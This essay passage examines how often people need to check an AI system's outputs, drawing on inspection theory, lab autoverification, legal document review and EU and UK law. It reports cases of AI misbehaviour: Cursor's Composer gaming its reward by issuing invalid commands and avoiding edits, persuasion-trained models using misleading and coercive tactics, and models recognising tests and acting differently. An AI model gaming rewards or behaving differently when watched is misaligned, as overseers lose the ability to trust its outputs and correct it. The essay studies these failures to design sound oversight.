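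The best choice of labels also depends on the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), a good label cost $1 and a weak one 10 cents. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between roughly $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024.

For training, checking new drafts is better than re-checking accepted briefs. The analyst's labels are already good, since about 99% of briefs with one clean check are right. In five hours, the analyst could re-check 60 accepted briefs and correct about 0.5 wrong labels on average, or check 60 new drafts and add about 59 correct labels.

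However, this assumes that reviewers' mistakes are random. Sheng and colleagues generated their wrong labels at random, and they note that real people's errors would probably be correlated. A majority vote can't fix a mistake that every analyst makes, such as accepting a figure that the company later corrected. *CleanRM* (2026) suggests using a few very reliable labels to correct a reward model trained on many unreliable ones. The desk could produce such labels by checking a small random sample of briefs against later filings.

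Training also makes each re-check somewhat more valuable, because the re-check can correct a training label as well as the brief. A third check of a brief is worth the time if finding an error saves at least 2,975 minutes, so it would be just worthwhile if each wrong label led to two more escaped errors that each wasted 1,000 minutes. One wrong label among many thousands probably does much less harm than that, but the harm from hundreds of similar wrong labels could add up.

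### How often someone has to check

Occasional checks can stop training from favouring a flaw, if the penalty is large enough. Consider the brief with the old debt figure again. Let $g$ be the extra reward it earns, compared with a brief that flags the gap, if nobody notices the flaw. Let $L$ be the reward it loses, by the same comparison, if someone does. If someone checks with probability $a$ and a check finds the flaw with probability $d$, the flaw's average advantage is

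$$(1-ad)\,g - ad\,L$$

Training favours the flaw unless

$$a \ge \frac{g}{d\,(g+L)}$$

With $g = 1$, $L = 9$ and $d = 0.8$, the desk has to check at least one in eight briefs. If it checked one in ten, the flaw would still earn 0.2 more on average than the honest alternative. If it checked none, nothing in training would discourage the flaw, which would earn the full extra 1.

The share of briefs the desk has to check rises quickly as the flaw gets harder to see. If a check finds the flaw only 20% of the time, the desk has to check half of all briefs. If a check finds it less than 10% of the time, training still favors the flaw even when the desk checks every brief. Comparing briefs with the original filing therefore can never discourage figures that only a later filing would expose. If searching later filings always found those figures, analysts would need to do it for only one brief in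 ten.

Jain's simplified rewards set a much stricter requirement. A bad suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and loses 0.25 otherwise, while showing nothing earns 0. Training therefore discourages bad suggestions only if programmers reject at least 75% of them. That rate may be reasonable for a line of code that a programmer can read before accepting. With the same rewards for briefs, an analyst who finds 80% of the errors in the briefs they check would have to check at least 94% of all briefs.

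A check affects what the system learns only if its result reaches the training data. If the analyst corrects an accepted brief but the brief is still marked "accepted" in the developer's record, the system is trained as if nobody had checked it.

### Changing the reward instead

The developer may find it easier to change the reward than to get people to check more. If the desk checks only one brief in ten, raising $L$ from 9 to 11.5 is enough to stop the reward from favouring the flaw. A better change would be to reward a brief that flags a missing figure as much as one that looks complete. Using the old figure would then earn nothing extra, so any checking that sometimes caught it would discourage it.

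Another option is to train only on briefs that someone has checked. The flaw would then lose 7 on average whether the desk checked half of the briefs or one in 100, though fewer checks would give the developer less training data. This approach treats the quality of an unchecked brief as unknown, whereas counting the brief as approved would reward any errors in it.

Reviewers must choose at random which briefs to check, as Cursor's experience with its coding agent, Composer, illustrates. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command when trying to use a tool, such as one for reading a file. Composer then began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such examples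 as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward again. More checks of Composer's code wouldn't have solved either problem, because Composer was earning rewards by avoiding the work.

Instructions are a weaker remedy. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that were rewarded only for persuading someone and learned misleading and coercive tactics. Training could also make them worse at detecting fabricated claims. Giving them examples of honest persuasion beforehand helped at first, but they soon returned to the old tactics. Some models identified the prohibited tactics in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

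Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making sycophancy more common. But to apply it, the developer needs a way to recognise when the model is agreeing with a false belief. Likewise, someone has to find examples of an error that reviewers can't see before the developer can penalise it.

Rewarding a flaw may also cause harm beyond the flaw itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI describe a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit faulty rewards became misaligned in other ways too. It isn't clear whether ordinary review errors would have this effect, since exploiting a reward in a coding exercise is quite different from producing a brief with an old debt figure.

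### Checks that a system can predict

A clean record is a weaker guide to future briefs if the system keeps learning. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. At that pace, the developer of the briefs system could release about 1,000 versions in the 30 weeks the desk needs to collect 598 re-checks.

The record is also a weaker guide if the system behaves differently when it is likely to be checked. Inspection theory, a branch of game theory, studies how an inspector with limited time can discourage violations. It shows that predictable inspections can fail to discourage violations in whatever goes unchecked. If the desk always checks the first five of every 40 briefs, and the system can tell where a brief comes in the sequence, training can discourage the flaw in those five and favour it in the other 35. If the desk chooses the five at random, training doesn't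 favour the flaw in any of the 40.

The clue can be much less obvious than a brief's place in a sequence. A desk that re-checks every difficult brief and a random tenth of the ordinary ones may check well over 12.5% overall. But the system can often tell the two kinds apart, because the accounts show whether the company has restated them. If nobody else checks the ordinary briefs, training will still favour the flaw in them, because 10% is below the threshold. The desk needs to re-check at least 12.5% of each group the system can distinguish.

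Inspection theory also suggests why stopping completely may not last. If the desk checks every brief, training doesn't reward the flaw, so the flaw should become rare and the checks become a waste of time. If the desk then stops, training rewards the flaw again. In the simplest model, the two sides balance when the desk checks 12.5% of briefs and the flaw appears in 0.625% of them, the break-even error rate. Real training may swing back and forth instead of settling there. Even so, the desk has a reason to continue some random checks when the errors they find no longer justify the time, because the checks help keep those errors rare.

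Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated computer and behave differently than it does with real users. This is an interview remark, not a measurement, and it doesn't show that a model could predict which briefs an analyst will re-check.

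Re-checks are easier to disguise than tests set up in advance, because they happen after the system has finished. If the desk draws its random sample only after accepting the briefs, and nothing in the system's instructions or data reveals which ones it will choose, the system can't tell whether the brief it is writing will be re-checked.

### When retraining can limit the harm

*Low-stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to think that people can tolerate some undetected errors if they keep checking and retraining. It calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to retrain the system. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but people will see this in new data and correct it by retraining.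 The total loss stays small because no single decision can do much harm.

Christiano states this as a bound. Suppose the system makes $T$ decisions, the most that any one of them can lose is $\rho$, and it takes $k$ decisions before retraining on new data takes effect. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that always pursues the right aims, to be at most on the order of

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

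The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. Four times as many decisions would double the total loss and halve the average, while retraining twice as fast would halve both.

This bound is too loose to help the desk set a number. If retraining took a week, or 20 briefs, the desk would need about 10 million briefs before the average fell to the equivalent of one escaped error in 160, ignoring the constant that the bound leaves out. Such bounds have also been proved only for simpler learning problems with a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano argues that neural networks will probably behave similarly, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this.

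A rough estimate for the desk is more encouraging. If it re-checks a random eighth of accepted briefs and finds 80% of the errors in them, about 9 errors will escape on average before it finds the first one. If it then returns to full review while the developer spends four weeks retraining the system, about one more error would escape, assuming 20 briefs a week and a 5% error rate. The total loss would be roughly 10,000 minutes, or about 20 working days, which is serious but recoverable.

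Both the bound and this estimate depend on feedback that reflects the real harm. Christiano's argument assumes that training can use the true value of each decision. If reviewers can't see an error, their approvals don't provide that value, and retraining on more of them would only reinforce the error. Christiano also warns that a situation could deteriorate in thousands of steps, each too small to be alarming and too complicated for people to understand.

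The argument fails when one error can do irreversible harm. If the system could also transfer clients' money, any of the 9 errors missed before the first one is caught might empty an account, and retraining wouldn't bring the money back. Someone would have to approve each large transfer before it went through, or the firm could lower the stakes by capping transfers and delaying them long enough for a person to cancel them.

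## Rules already in use for ending human review

Clinical laboratories, lawyers and legislators have written rules about when a machine's output needs human review. Laboratories have gone furthest in letting people stop reviewing, although most of the software they use for this doesn't learn.

### How laboratories release results without review

Traditionally, a specialist looked at every blood test result before a doctor received it. With *autoverification*, software releases a result without human review if it passes a set of rules, and otherwise sends it to a specialist.

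Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software releases a result only if:

- the analyser has passed its quality control, in which staff test samples with known values, and has reported no fault
- the result is within a set range and isn't *critical*, meaning abnormal enough to suggest a threat to the patient's life
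- the result is consistent with related results from the same patient
- the result hasn't changed too much since the patient's last test.

The last rule is called a *delta check*. The largest change it allows is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}$$

where $CV_A$ is the analyser's own variation and $CV_I$ is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. For the thyroid test TSH, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, give figures of 7.1% and 21.2%, so the limit is about 62%. A delta check can catch a mislabelled tube, because another person's result may well differ by more than that. Running the same tube again would only reproduce the wrong person's result.

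At Çinpolat's hospital, the software released 71% of results but only 21% of complete tubes. Staff usually run several tests on each tube, and any of the results can break a rule. Even a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the normal range. The median wait fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

Çinpolat couldn't say how many results the software wrongly released, because nobody had compared all its decisions with a specialist's. Miler, Nikolac Gabaj and Šimić, in *Verification of automated review, release and reporting of results*, made that comparison for 246,579 results from another laboratory. The rules would have released 198,879 results, and specialists objected to 45 of those, or about one in 4,400. The specialists would have released 2,057 results that the rules held back.

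In that study, an error is a released result that a specialist would have stopped, which is not quite the same as a wrong result. A specialist can't tell that a tube came from the wrong patient if the number looks plausible. Specialists also disagree with one another, so the software could match their decisions closely without being much safer for patients, who bear most of the harm from missed errors.

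Gao and colleagues used sampled review in a trial at a Beijing hospital. They rechecked 151 of the 4,540 results their software had released and found no errors. By the zero-failure bound, up to about 2% of the released results, or roughly 90, could still have been wrong.

### What makes a laboratory start reviewing again

Laboratories test autoverification before they rely on it. At Çinpolat's hospital, the test took about six months and covered roughly 1.3 million results. Specialists continued to review results while a column on their screens showed what the software would have done. They noticed that unstable voltage and changes in the water supply were slightly shifting some electrolyte results, which the software still passed, so the laboratory narrowed the range for automatic release. If the specialists had stopped reviewing when the software first seemed to work, they would probably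 have missed these shifts.

*National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) sets out when Croatian laboratories should return to human review. Software should never release a critical result, and a failed quality control check should stop automatic release. Staff should retest the rules for automatic release after any change to them or to the analysers, and at least once a year at first. They should also be able to stop automatic release at any time.

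ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, has similar requirements. According to a checklist for the standard from the accreditation body PJLA, *ISO/IEC 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023), a laboratory that discovers faulty work must also assess results it may already have released. It must specify who can authorise work to resume. The last successful quality control check is a natural point to look back to.

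The analyst's desk could copy this by having the AI system write a brief each morning about a company whose figures the desk already knows. If the brief had a wrong figure, the desk would have good reason to stop accepting briefs without re-checks. A correct brief would be weaker evidence than a successful quality control, because the system might still get other companies wrong.

Most laboratories can also rely on an old clean record for longer than the desk can, because their autoverification systems use fixed rules rather than a learned model. The rules change only when somebody edits them, and specialists' approvals don't alter them.

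*Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compares machine-learning models with the fixed rules a Thai hospital uses to decide which blood counts need human review. The rules caught 89% of the counts that needed review, but also held back 54% of those that didn't. The best model caught 95% and held back only 19%, though it would still have released about 190 of the roughly 3,900 test counts that needed review. The hospital hadn't yet used the model for patients, and the paper recommends monitoring any such model for declining accuracy.

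In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) describe a learned system that passed 88% of biochemistry reports in a working laboratory, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. They found that few studies test such systems in routine use. They also warn about training on past decisions. In one clinical system, the AI had influenced the human judgments that its developers later used to retrain it, which distorted the new version's apparent accuracy. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest testing later versions on cases that people have reviewed independently.

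### Repeating critical results

Laboratories also have long re-checked their results. In CAP Today's *Critical value repeats*, the laboratory director Peter Howanitz recalls that when laboratories began reporting critical values in 1979, they always ran the test twice because it was less precise than it is now. Many kept repeating tests after the analysers improved.

*An examination of the usefulness of repeat testing practices* (Deetz, Nolan and Scott, 2012) reports that 668 of 25,553 repeats (2.6%) revealed an error, meaning that the two results differed by more than an accepted limit. Only 102 of these errors were in results within the range that the analyser could measure reliably. Repeating critical tests delayed results by a median of 5 to 17 minutes, depending on the test.

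Niu, Yan and colleagues (2013), in *Utility and Necessity of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, found a similar pattern in 601 critical results. Repeating the test changed the result by more than the limit in 2.1% of cases within the measuring range and 41.4% of cases outside it. They therefore recommend repeating the test only when the result is outside the measuring range.

Fewer than 2.1% of repeats would change what a doctor does, because the second result was still critical in 7 of those 12 cases. The other five results moved out of the critical range, but one was a potassium level that rose from 2.49 to 3.00, which is still below normal. If each repeat took 10 minutes, the laboratory would delay critical results by a total of about 19 hours for each of those five corrections.

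*Critical lab results* (Higgins, 2014) summarises a study of 86 laboratories in which more than 99% of repeated critical results were still critical. In a quarter of the laboratories, repeating the test delayed results by at least 10 minutes. A fifth of the laboratories had heard from clinical staff at least once in the previous year that such a delay had harmed a patient's care. The summary doesn't include how often a repeat prevented harm, so these reports alone aren't enough to decide whether to stop repeating tests.

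A laboratory can also set written rules for when to repeat a test instead of ending repeats altogether. *Termination of Repeat Testing in Chemical Laboratories Based on Practice Guidelines* (Soleimani, Azadi and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of replacing staff members' own judgment with written limits at an Iranian transplant hospital. The share of tests repeated fell by 38%, and the delay from repeats fell by 36%. Soleimani and colleagues conclude that a strict policy on repeats is better than no repeats.

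However, the written rules barely improved the choice of which tests to repeat. About 77% of repeats were unnecessary before the change and 74% after it. The number of useful repeats per thousand tests fell from about 15 to 11, so if the two months' samples were similar, the laboratory missed some errors it would previously have caught.

Even so, about a quarter of the repeats revealed an error, a much larger share than in the other studies. This is partly because Soleimani and colleagues counted smaller differences as errors. Their limit for calcium was 0.82%, while Niu and colleagues allowed about 10%. A laboratory that wants to stop repeating tests should first decide how large a change would matter to a patient.

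### Documents that nobody reads

In a lawsuit, one side may have to search a million documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software can rank the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top until few relevant ones turn up. Unlike most autoverification, this software often learns from the lawyers' decisions to improve its ranking.

Before leaving the rest unread, the lawyers can run an *elusion test*. According to *Evaluate Classifier*, a guide from Reveal, which sells such software, people read a random sample of the documents the software judged irrelevant. The share that turns out to be relevant is the *elusion rate*. If the rate is too high, the lawyers should train the software further.

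Suppose the software sets aside 100,000 documents, and the lawyers read 300 of them and find nothing relevant. By the zero-failure bound, the elusion rate could still be almost 1% at 95% confidence, or roughly 990 relevant documents in the pile. If the lawyers recognise only 80% of relevant documents, the limit rises to about 1,240.

Whether 990 is a lot depends on how many relevant documents the lawyers have already found. If they have found 9,000, they have at least 90% of the total, but if they have found 500, they may have only a third. This share is called *recall*. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide from another software company, recommends estimating recall as well as elusion when users aren't sure which test to choose. It notes that the people receiving the documents, especially government regulators, often ask for a recall estimate.

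Relativity's recall test samples from all the documents, including those that lawyers have already read, and reuses the lawyers' decisions about them. This saves time, but some of those decisions may be wrong or out of date. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional association for people who manage electronic evidence, lists several reasons for inconsistent decisions. The instructions may have changed during the review, new documents may not suit the old instructions, and reviewers may have left. People may also read less carefully if they know that every document in the sample came from the discarded pile. Mixing in documents from the relevant pile, without labels, would help.

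Retraining the software until it passes an elusion test can also mislead, because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck. If 1% of the discarded documents are relevant and retraining doesn't help, there is a 22% chance that at least one of five 300-document samples will contain no relevant documents.

Newer systems can use a language model to judge documents according to written instructions. Relativity's April 2026 guidance, *Prompt Criteria validation statistics*, separates testing those instructions from testing whether a review is complete. Good results on the first test are a reason to use the instructions on more documents, but lawyers still need the second test before they end the review.

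The side that reads the documents usually decides when to stop. It saves money by stopping early, and may also prefer not to find some of the documents. The other side bears much of the harm from missed documents because it may never see the evidence it needs, so it has good reason to ask for the sample size and the recall estimate. Review should restart if a test fails, a new batch of documents arrives, or the definition of relevance changes.

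### Stopping early in systematic reviews

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, use similar software to screen abstracts, but they are often looking for far fewer documents. Suppose they have found 50 relevant studies and 9,600 abstracts remain unread. If they read a sample of 300 and found nothing relevant, they could still have missed about 95 studies, almost twice as many as they have found. To show with 95% confidence that they had missed fewer than three, they would need to read about 63% of the remaining abstracts and again find nothing relevant.

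Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao’s Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, propose a different way to decide. Chao's estimator is related to Polya's method for two proofreaders. If several models search the same abstracts, and they find $f_1$ relevant studies that only one model picked out and $f_2$ that exactly two did, the simplest version estimates the number still missing as

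$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

With six studies in the first group and nine in the second, about two would be missing. The researchers could stop if they were willing to miss two. The estimate may be too low if every model tends to overlook the same studies, such as those with unusual wording in their abstracts.

A statistical rule can't determine how many missed studies are acceptable, because missing one small study may make no difference, while missing a large trial could reverse the conclusion and affect how doctors treat patients. In *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, a paper for a November 2026 conference, Frederickson argues that people who review AI screening do two different jobs. They verify that studies meet fixed criteria, and in borderline cases they judge whether missing a relevant study is worse than including an irrelevant one. Adding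 another reviewer won't settle such cases unless the researchers have written down how to make that trade-off, and they need the same written guidance to decide when to stop.

### What the law requires of human reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its outputs.

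Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every output. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so an organisation could probably review only a sample of outputs for some high-risk systems. But the article doesn't mention sampling or set an error rate below which people may stop checking. Telling reviewers about over-reliance also doesn't show that they have avoided it, so an organisation would need to test them, for example by planting errors in the outputs.

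The article is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. Where the requirement applies, it covers every identification, however accurate the system has been in the past.

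An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or biometric identification. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The analyst's company briefs probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. An organisation can't avoid this restriction by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

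In the UK, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers law enforcement, defines a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean*, a legal guide for employers, explains that a person must be actively and genuinely involved, be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority to change it. A manager who rejects every applicant the software rejects, without reading the applications, would probably not meet this standard.

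This makes it hard to count sampled review as human involvement in every decision. Suppose software rejects 1,000 job applicants, and a manager properly reviews a random 100 of them before the rejections go out. The other 900 decisions are still solely automated because nobody has considered those applicants, even if the sample shows that the software makes few mistakes.

UK employers may still be able to let those 900 decisions stand. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that new rules replaced the UK's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and made solely automated decisions easier to use. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a general ban to a right of challenge. Organisations must tell people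 about these decisions and let them respond, challenge the outcome and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records. In the EU, the employer would need one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent.

None of these laws sets a sampling rate or a number of correct decisions after which human review may end. Nor do they require errors to be measured the way laboratories and lawyers measure them. The test under data protection law is whether a person had real influence over the decision, which is hard to tell from a record of approvals. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply this test inconsistently.

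The events that restart review also differ. Under the AI Act, an organisation must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system's use endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under data protection law, a challenge from the person affected can lead a human to review that one decision again. That person bears most of the harm from a missed error, but a rejected applicant may not know that the software misread their qualifications. If only one in 20 wrongly rejected applicants complained, five complaints would mean about 100 mistakes, so an employer shouldn't treat a small number of challenges as evidence that it can safely stop checking.
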